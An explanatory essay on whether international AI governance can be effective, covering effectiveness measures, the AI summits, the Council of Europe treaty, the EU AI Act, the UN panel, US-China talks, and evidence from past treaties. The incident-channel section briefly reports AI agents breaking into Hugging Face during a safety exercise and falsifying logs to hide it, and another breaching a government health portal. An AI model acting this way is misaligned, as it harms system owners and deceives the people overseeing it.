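# Will International Governance of AI Be Effective?

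## What would it mean for international governance of AI to be effective?

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the body of rules, institutions and agreements by which states, and sometimes companies, jointly steer the development and use of AI. It ranges from treaties with inspectors to statements of principles signed at summits. People who study it disagree about whether it will do much good, partly because they disagree about politics and partly because they mean different things by "effective".

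### Why AI is an international problem

Much of the harm from AI stays inside one country. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) recounts two cases, neither of which required a treaty to prevent. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, an automated system for detecting mistaken social security payments, issued 400,000 debts that the government later had to cancel. In the Netherlands, an algorithm led to wrongful demands that families repay child benefits, which pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty and brought down the government.

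Other harms do cross borders. Someone in one country can use a model built in a second country to attack a hospital's computers in a third, and people anywhere can use a model that its developer publishes for download. Accidents can cross borders too, because products all over the world rely on the same few models. In these cases, the people harmed often live under a different government from the one with power over the developer. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists easier access to biological weapons and weaker cyber security among the fears policymakers have raised.

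Governments also want AI for their armed forces, but a state that spends an extra year testing an autonomous weapon may fall behind a rival that skips the tests. Tallberg and colleagues compare this pressure to the nuclear race of the twentieth century and warn that it could lead states to overlook safety. Civilian regulation faces a similar pressure: if looser rules give a country's firms an advantage, every government has a reason to loosen its own, and all of them may end up with less protection than any of them wanted.

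In 2023 Tallberg and colleagues described AI development as the work of a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe. The leading developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are now mostly American or Chinese. This helps in one way, because problems among few states are easier to resolve than global ones, according to *Intergovernmental Institutions* (Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on environmental agreements. But the two governments whose consent matters most are strategic rivals, and everyone else has little authority over the developers whose systems they have to live with.

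### What the different instruments can do

Only a binding treaty can combine legal limits with an inspectorate and penalties fixed in advance. But treaties are slow to negotiate and bind only the states that consent to them. Mitchell and colleagues describe a trade-off in which stricter and more precise treaties may deter some states from joining but have a greater effect on the behaviour of those that do join. States can also add binding rules on AI to existing treaties. For example, a 2015 amendment to the 1968 Vienna convention on road traffic added provisions on AI in vehicles.

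A voluntary commitment is a public promise without legal force, so signatories can abandon it without legal penalty. Companies can sign it alongside governments, and the signatories can revise it as the technology changes. The Carnegie Endowment expects early progress to come mostly from such commitments, because it thinks formal conventions will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

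Technical standards are agreed ways of doing or measuring something, such as testing whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. They can spread through commerce because firms like to build one product they can sell everywhere. With a common standard, two governments know they are measuring the same danger, but each must still decide how to respond to an alarming result.

A scientific panel, for which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the usual model, gives governments a shared account of the facts. It restrains nobody, and it would be easy to dismiss it for that reason. Yet Mitchell and colleagues cite a comparison of two databases of international regimes in which agreed knowledge accompanied effective regimes more often than any other factor did. (Well-understood problems may simply be easier to solve, so panels may deserve less credit than the correlation suggests.)

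The most modest instrument is the incident channel, a line of communication that governments set up in advance so that one can warn another of an accident, or ask about a strange event before assuming it was an attack. A channel is meant to keep an incident from growing into a crisis, and does little to make incidents rarer.

Governments will probably use all of these at once. The Carnegie Endowment calls the likely result a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. This overlap makes it hard to tell which measure caused an improvement. Mitchell and colleagues observe that air pollution in Europe may have fallen because of an international convention, European Union directives or both. The same problem would arise with an AI treaty that worked alongside standards and company promises.

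### Output, outcome and impact

Political scientists distinguish between an institution's output, outcome and impact. Output is the rules, policies and programmes it adopts. Outcome is the change in behaviour among those the rules address, and impact is the effect on the underlying problem. Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2015), in *The Performance of International Organizations*, give the example of an endangered species. The output is an organisation's resolution to protect the species, the outcome is whether governments carry it out, and the impact is the effect on the species' population.

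Suppose governments agree that AI developers must test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. The signed agreement is the output. The outcome would be that developers run the tests and hold back models that fail. The impact would be fewer serious incidents, but testing doesn't guarantee this because the tests might miss important dangers.

Output is by far the easiest to count. A Council of Europe inventory recorded 166 AI governance initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, and 154 by national authorities. Those totals don't show whether any developer changed its behaviour. Output is also the easiest to attribute, which is one reason the 2015 paper prefers it for comparing organisations. Impact is harder to attribute because it can have other causes. For example, a developer may have tested its models because its customers or insurers insisted.

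People also confuse compliance with effectiveness. Compliance means that parties do what an agreement says. Effectiveness is how far the agreement reduces the problem it addresses, compared with what would have happened without it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, uses a slightly weaker definition of effectiveness, desired changes in behaviour, and still finds that either can exist without the other. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was close to perfect (though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures), but the quotas had almost no effect. Most drivers break speed limits, but the limits still slow traffic. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles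 an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent within months.

The whaling pattern is a particular danger in international law because governments write their own obligations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly keep their treaties, but warn that this is not reassuring because states tend to keep treaties that require little of them. If an AI agreement required each developer to run only the safety tests it already runs, every developer would comply from the first day, but the agreement would have no effect.

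### Putting a number on effectiveness

Judging whether an agreement was effective requires a no-agreement baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Sulphur dioxide emissions in eastern Europe fell steeply in the decade after governments agreed a protocol to reduce them in 1985. But the region's economies also collapsed in that decade, and factory closures would have cut emissions even without the protocol.

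Helm and Sprinz (1999), working at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, proposed a score that builds the baseline in, and published it in a journal as *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000). It became known as the Oslo-Potsdam solution, after the cities where its main contributors worked. For a harm that one wants to reduce, the formula is:

**effectiveness = (no-agreement baseline − actual result) ÷ (no-agreement baseline − best collective result)**

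A score of 0 means the agreement made no difference, and 1 means it did as much as a perfect agreement could have. Helm and Sprinz write the terms in the opposite order because they count reductions in pollution, where more is better, but the score is the same.

The best collective result usually still includes some harm, because preventing all of it would cost too much. Helm and Sprinz give the example of a worldwide defence against asteroids, which would be good in principle but prohibitively expensive. In their model, a country acting alone cuts its pollution until the next cut would cost more than the damage it prevents at home. If all countries acted as one, each would keep cutting until the next cut would cost more than the damage it prevents worldwide. The difference between these two levels of pollution is the most an agreement could achieve. Helm and Sprinz don't judge a treaty by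 its own targets, because an unambitious treaty could then score well by meeting them.

Suppose there are 60 serious incidents a year under an AI agreement. If there would have been 100 without the agreement, and the best that countries could have achieved together is 20, the agreement has prevented 40 incidents out of a possible 80 and scores 0.5. If there would have been only 70 without it, the agreement has prevented 10 out of a possible 50 and scores 0.2. The score therefore depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement, which nobody can observe. It also depends on the estimate of the best achievable result. If that is 50 instead of 20, and the baseline is still 100, the same agreement scores 0.8.

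Simply comparing the years before and after the agreement would probably be misleading for AI, because use of the technology is growing so quickly. If there were 50 incidents in the year before the agreement and 60 in the year after, the agreement would look like a failure. But if there would have been 100 without it, the agreement achieved half of the possible reduction.

The same problem arises in real cases. The 1985 sulphur protocol required its signatories to cut emissions, or the flow of them across borders, by 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. Emissions fell by 49 per cent across the European countries that Helm and Sprinz studied, which included non-signatories. Helm and Sprinz estimated the baseline from interviews in ten countries with senior experts from government, environmental groups and universities, and from the judgement of a long-standing specialist in the agreement. They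 estimated that emissions would have fallen by 41 per cent without the treaty, which is more than the treaty required. The protocol scored 0.39. A companion protocol on nitrogen oxides scored 0.31, but its baseline rested on the specialist's estimates alone, and Helm and Sprinz advise caution about it.

Other researchers have since used statistical methods to study protocols under the same air-pollution convention, and most found little effect on emissions. Case studies of environmental agreements in general tend to report more favorable results. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this is partly because statistical studies estimate an average effect across all members, while case studies look for influence on particular states. They leave open whether the findings can be reconciled.

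Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, respond to the political scientist Oran Young's objections to the formula. Young argued that the baseline assumes no cooperation at all, which makes any agreement look better than it is, and that it leaves out forces such as technological change. He also doubted that people could agree on what the "best" result is, and worried that an agreement might score highly even if its side effects did more harm than good. Hovi and colleagues concede some of this. Their main defence is that every theory leaves things out, and that if the errors stay roughly constant, the formula can still show whether a change in the rules made an agreement better or worse. Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, replied that the revised version still had not solved the problems with either the baseline or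 the best result. Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, added that the measure handles time inadequately.

The defence looks weaker for AI than for acid rain, because the errors are unlikely to stay constant while the technology changes this fast. Young's point about side effects also applies to AI. An agreement that halved incidents by blocking useful medical systems would get the same score as one that halved them without side effects.

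Effectiveness is also harder to judge for AI than for acid rain because some of the most serious worries about AI concern catastrophes that have never happened. Ten years without one could result from an excellent agreement or from a useless one combined with good luck. For such harms, even the "actual result" is a guess about probabilities. So people may still disagree about whether an AI agreement worked long after it takes effect, even with full access to the records.

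### Three expectations

Pessimists expect agreements on AI to leave the world much as it would be without them. They think competing states and companies will refuse any burdensome rule and evade the rules they do accept.

Optimists expect self-interest to make international governance work. They think that because no government wants an AI disaster and none can prevent one alone, governments will cooperate seriously once the danger is clear enough.

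On the conditional view, effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on collective decisions that governments, companies and publics have yet to make. Someone who takes this view can say which decisions would raise or lower the score without claiming to know which ones will be made.

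## What have governments agreed on AI so far, and has it changed anything?

By December 2026 governments had signed declarations at four AI summits, written a treaty, created a scientific panel at the United Nations and agreed on an incident channel between Washington and Beijing. Nearly all of this consists of texts and institutions. There is some evidence that it has changed behavior, mostly in what AI companies publish and whom they allow to test their models. There is no good evidence yet that it has affected the harms from AI.

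### Four summits and a code of conduct

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration committed them to little beyond further talks, but the summit resulted in a shared scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test the most capable models.

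The promises became more specific at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but the specific ones came from companies. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each company would specify which risks it considered intolerable, and promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Governments said they would work on their own risk thresholds.

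The declaration from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, contained no such thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain declined, for what seem to be nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

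All three countries and more than 80 others endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It relies on voluntary initiatives and devotes much more space to spreading the benefits of AI than to catastrophe. The number of signatories roughly tripled in a little over two years, while the declarations focused less on the dangers that had prompted the first summit. This fits the trade-off between strictness and membership that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

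In October 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. The code covers testing, security and incident reporting. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) later added a common questionnaire, and it publishes the companies' answers. This is a small outcome, because outsiders can now compare what the companies say about themselves. But participation is voluntary and the companies write their own answers, so a good report doesn't prove that a company's practices are good.

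### The binding rules

In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. Parties must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. However, signatories have to carry out the treaty only if they ratify it, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three Council members.

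The treaty has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. Each party can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty could therefore help the victims of something like Australia's Robodebt scheme, but it would not cover a race to build autonomous weapons or, for the most part, a dangerous model that a developer had trained but not yet released.

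The European Union's AI Act is domestic law, but it has more force abroad than most of the international texts. Stanciuc (2026), in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*, calls it one of the few binding frameworks in force. The Act covers any developer that puts an AI system on the European market, wherever it is based. It also covers some systems run elsewhere if people use their output in Europe. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

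In 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they are meeting these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, although the law still applies to it.

A company might follow the European rules everywhere because running one set of procedures is cheaper, but it could also follow them only for its European products, or keep a product out of Europe. People outside Europe may therefore benefit from the Act, but their governments have no say in it and can't rely on it.

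### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for non-military AI. One is a scientific panel that summarises research without recommending policies. The other is an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject with companies, researchers and civil society.

The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that they serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments, companies and the UN itself. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

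The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than a week before the first dialogue. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on economies, security, human rights and children. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Bengio went further in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), saying that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

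This dilemma limits what the panel's reports can achieve. If governments wait for the panel's firm conclusions before accepting burdensome rules, they could act too late, and the panel has no authority to tell them which rules to adopt in the meantime.

The dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Every government had an equal seat, which matters to countries that use AI systems but have had little influence over the rules for them. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group that put capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first. If that reflects what governments want, a global agreement on safety may have to come with such help for poorer countries.

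Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the meeting, hoped it would be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter. The dialogue had a much smaller mandate. It is a forum for discussion that ends in a summary by its co-chairs and cannot adopt binding rules. Its most definite result is another meeting, in New York in May 2027, for which the panel will prepare its next annual report.

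The United States opposes a governing role for the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told a UN meeting in September 2025 that Washington rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. That summer's AI summits showed the US and China growing further apart, according to a July background paper, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The panel can work without American support, but any rules that came out of the dialogue would have little effect if the United States, home to many of the leading developers, ignored them.

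### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest. The Geneva channel collapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

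The two sides had also come to Geneva for different purposes. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing security risks.

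China announced a new AI dialogue after President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and details began to appear when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet that promised an AI incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet by November. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The fact sheet left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

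In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the US and China would next exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

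Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese firms can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies, and talked for about an hour.

The Chinese and American governments have given different accounts of what they agreed about AI. The Chinese account comes from an official summary of Xi and Trump's meeting, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from the state news agency. The American account comes mainly from Bessent's interview with CNBC on 20 November and Trump's press briefing the same day.

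| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel (September) | Written, in a White House fact sheet | Confirmed by the government |
| Keeping AI under human control | Bessent named human judgment as an aim in his 10 November speech | Written, as something Xi said both countries should ensure |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent on television | No mention in the summary of the meeting |
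| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Agreed, according to Trump at his briefing | No mention in the summary of the meeting |

The military agreement has attracted the most attention, and the evidence for it is Bessent's remarks. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the leaders reached a real understanding that China preferred not to publicise, or whether Bessent made Xi's general point about human control more specific in retelling it.

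Even Bessent's words allow more than one reading. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The second rule is much weaker, because a general could approve an operation in the morning and leave software to choose hundreds of targets during the day. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

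It is also unclear how much difference the agreement would make if both sides kept it. The Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, so the United States could probably comply with the weaker reading without doing anything new. China might have to change more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. They would still count as "involved" even if they approved every recommendation.

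Trump's other remarks make the "joint guardrails" hard to interpret. In a speech at the Shenzhen summit he said that the United States opposed and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he also called for care with its "bad elements". A day or so later he told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would establish guardrails together. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

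Perhaps Trump objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a deal between two leaders. That would fit his government's vote against the UN panel and its willingness to set up a channel with Beijing. It fits less well with his opposition to "anything" that would control the technology. The guardrails have not yet been put in writing, so there is not even a text to assess.

The chip restrictions are easier to interpret because they are in force as law, they affect what Chinese developers can do, and Washington decided on them alone. Bessent sees no conflict between the restrictions and the talks because he thinks the agreement on human involvement has nothing to do with competition. He may be right that rivals can cooperate to avoid accidents while they compete. The meeting went ahead three days after the new rules, which is mildly encouraging because Beijing could have cancelled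 the AI talks in protest.

### What the incident channel still needs

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that to make the channel work, each country first needs a domestic system that obliges its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise a government might learn about an accident from the news or from the other government. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

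The threshold may be the hardest of these to settle. Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

These thresholds would have different results. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. If such agents breached a Chinese portal, Triolo's trigger would require an immediate call to Beijing. Under Chan's, American officials would first have to decide whether the harm was serious, and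 they might reasonably decide that it was not. Meanwhile, the Chinese officials who found the intruder would have to guess whether it was an accident or an attack. A channel is most useful in that situation, so Triolo's lower threshold looks better in this respect, although it would produce more calls and reveal more about each side's systems.

An honest report of an accident reveals something to a rival about what the model can do and how its developer lost control of it, which could be enough to stop a government from calling. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that whether it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

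Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. A technical office could handle most accidents, but it would need a fast way to alert the leaders to the few that might start a war. It would also need to outlast the officials who set it up, which the Geneva channel did not.

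Analysts disagree about how much further the talks can go. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both reluctant to accept restraints. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but she thinks even a modest agreement could lead to later ones. The history fits McGuire's view a little better, because the 2024 talks were also modest and led to little.

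### Proposals still on the table

Some proposals go well beyond anything governments have accepted. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called for an international agreement on "red lines", meaning things that AI systems must never do or be used for. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human permission. Ressa announced the call at the UN. The signatories, who included Bengio, asked governments to reach the agreement, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. With only weeks left before that deadline, the nearest thing to a red line between the two leading AI powers was the understanding that Bessent had described on television.

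The newest proposal comes from Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group's leaders to agree to a "pact" on common AI standards when they meet in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says that few people know what form the pact would take. Both Washington and Beijing would have to approve it, and Burnham is likely to begin with private talks instead of a public push.

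### Has anyone behaved differently?

The best evidence that an international agreement changed behaviour comes from the Seoul commitments. Most of the sixteen companies that signed went on to publish a safety framework. The timing suggests that the commitments mattered, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first days of February 2025, as the Paris deadline arrived. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul commitments, and other companies might have copied them anyway. Each company also chose its own definition of an intolerable risk. The agreement therefore probably led some companies to write frameworks sooner than they would have, a real but limited effect. It is much harder to establish whether it led any of them to hold back a model.

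Government testing is another plausible outcome. The British and American institutes have tested several frontier models before release, and in 2025 OpenAI credited the American institute with finding security flaws in an agent product, which the company then fixed. This is about the nearest thing to a documented impact. But the leading developers had promised Britain early access to their models in June 2023, months before the Bletchley summit. Much of the testing might therefore have happened without the summit, though it gave the institutes publicity and encouraged other countries to create their own.

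European law has had a clearer effect, since several American companies have accepted written safety duties they didn't have before. American policy may soon have an effect too. Six large companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. If they do, it will be mainly because of a domestic accord.

There is no public evidence that the other agreements have changed anyone's behaviour. No developer is known to have altered a model because of the UN panel or the Geneva dialogue, which is unsurprising because both began only a few months ago. Neither the US nor China has announced any use of the incident channel. Bessent had said he expected an exchange of testing methods, but neither his account of Shenzhen nor the Chinese government's mentions one. Neither country's army is known to have changed its procedures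 since then.

The only evidence that the agreements have had an impact is a few repaired flaws. The Hugging Face break-in happened after all four summits, so the agreements did not prevent every serious incident. They may have prevented others, but nobody has a credible estimate of how many would have happened without them.

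## How often have international agreements worked in other fields?

The AI agreements are too new to judge, but governments have long made treaties on other problems, and researchers have tried to measure what those treaties achieved. The broadest study concluded that most treaties fail to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, especially for the kind of treaty that might limit dangerous AI.

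### A review of 224 studies

There are more than 250,000 international treaties, and researchers have tested the effects of very few. Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Toronto, led a ten-year project to collect the existing tests. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, he says his team searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records to find 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects numerically. The team published its results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022.

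Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of the studies had enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties. Because the studies measured different things, from investment to torture, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. It then compared the results by policy field. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the number of treaties in each field and how many had an enforcement mechanism.

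| Policy field | Treaties | With enforcement | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects, consistently |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four fields |

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman link the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to some of the largest social benefits they found, including lower rates of child labour and easier migration to new member countries. But they link the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and worse human rights practices. They suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

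The team also compared four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement mechanisms. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. These mechanisms let a court, committee or other authority impose a specific sanction, such as a financial penalty or expulsion from a treaty body. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without one.

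That advice goes beyond the evidence. Outside trade and finance, only two of the 33 treaties had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental. Any other advantage those two had over the remaining 31 would look like an effect of enforcement. Nautilus also reports that trade treaties worked with or without such a mechanism. This may be because governments can respond to a trading partner's tariffs by raising their own, without needing a court. The team did, however, choose its comparisons before seeing the results. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included comparisons by policy field, enforcement and number of member countries.

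Limits on AI weapons or on dangerous frontier models would resemble a security treaty more than a trade deal, and the review has little evidence on security treaties. At least seven of the 28 treaties in the bottom row deal with human rights or the protection of civilians in war, so at most about 20 are security treaties, and probably far fewer. None of the security treaties had an enforcement mechanism, so the review can't show whether penalties would make one work. It gives some reason to expect little from an AI treaty without penalties, but this is uncertain, because Poirier and Hoffman say that many of the treaties outside trade may be "insufficiently studied".

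Some security agreements seem to work. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* examines agreements between pairs of countries on activities such as joint exercises, arms sales and sharing classified information. These agreements produced more cooperation when both partners had extensive ties to the same third countries, apparently because those ties bring the partners' policies closer together. The United States and China have few close security partners in common, so this finding gives little reason for optimism about an AI agreement between them.

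The number of countries also seemed to matter. Treaties negotiated by small groups had larger effects, and Poirier mentions fewer than about five countries as a favourable size. Large groups that decide by consensus may have to weaken a text until everyone can accept it. If so, talks between the US and China have better prospects than the UN's Geneva dialogue. But the successful treaties often came from trade and economic organisations and the unsuccessful ones from UN agencies, so it is hard to separate the effect of group size from that of subject.

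Treaties also appeared to have their largest effects when researchers measured from the date governments signed them. The effects were much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from entry into force. Hoffman's team credits the negotiations themselves, which bring officials and campaigners together and attract press attention. The safety frameworks that several AI companies published just before the Paris summit fit this pattern. Another possible explanation is that governments tend to sign a treaty when they have just changed their policy for other reasons, so the treaty may not have caused the change.

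### Is the verdict too harsh?

A treaty with no measurable effect may still have had one, because small or noisy samples can hide a real effect and an average can conceal changes in a few important countries. The Z-statistic may also make trade treaties look more effective relative to others, because it rises with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, and trade researchers often have figures for thousands of pairs of countries.

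Other research casts some doubt on the review's worst result, which was for the children's convention. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* cites an analysis by the political scientist Beth Simmons, who found that ratification slightly increased measles vaccination but had no significant effect on vaccination against another disease. The paper adds that results for human rights treaties vary with the treaty and the research method. Another political scientist, Christopher Fariss, argues that human rights monitors have become stricter over time. If he is right, a country's rating can fall even when its conduct hasn't changed, and researchers may wrongly blame a treaty it joined in the meantime.

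These objections weaken the general conclusion less than they weaken the claim that human rights treaties do harm. Poirier and Hoffman accept that the evidence needs to improve in quality and breadth.

### Who chooses to join

Better data would not remove the selection problem, because governments choose which treaties to join and often join those whose terms they already meant to follow. Members may therefore behave better than non-members even if the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour.

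Researchers disagree about how much a commitment to the International Monetary Fund changes what countries do. Members can commit not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that made this commitment were less likely to impose restrictions afterwards. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that countries tended to make it when they were already in a position to honour it, so it mostly screened countries instead of constraining them. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered that a treaty can do both. They also disputed von Stein's statistical method and argued that selection explained little of the difference between her results and Simmons's.

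Simmons and Hopkins are right that a government might join a treaty because it intends to behave well, and then keep to the rules in a crisis because it has joined. But estimates of how much of the good behaviour the treaty caused depend on statistical assumptions, and experts in the same field could not agree on these even for a subject with decades of financial records.

Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. Some governments ratify human rights treaties without intending to keep them, perhaps to join an international organisation. This may be why studies of the UN Convention Against Torture contradict each other. According to Down To Earth, one study found that countries were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that signing made torture more likely.

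The same difficulty will affect judging the European Union's code of practice for AI. Some of the companies that signed it already had safety frameworks, so if the signatories turn out to have better safety records than Meta, which refused to sign, that alone won't show that the code improved their records.

### Do states comply because treaties are easy?

*On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the best-known case for optimism about treaties, arguing that states generally tend to keep their agreements. In their view, governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, save effort by following settled rules, and feel some obligation to keep their word. When governments fail to comply, the cause is often an ambiguous text, a lack of money or trained staff, or the time it takes to change an economy. Chayes and Chayes thought no empirical procedure could establish the overall level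 of compliance, and offered general compliance as a better working assumption than general cheating.

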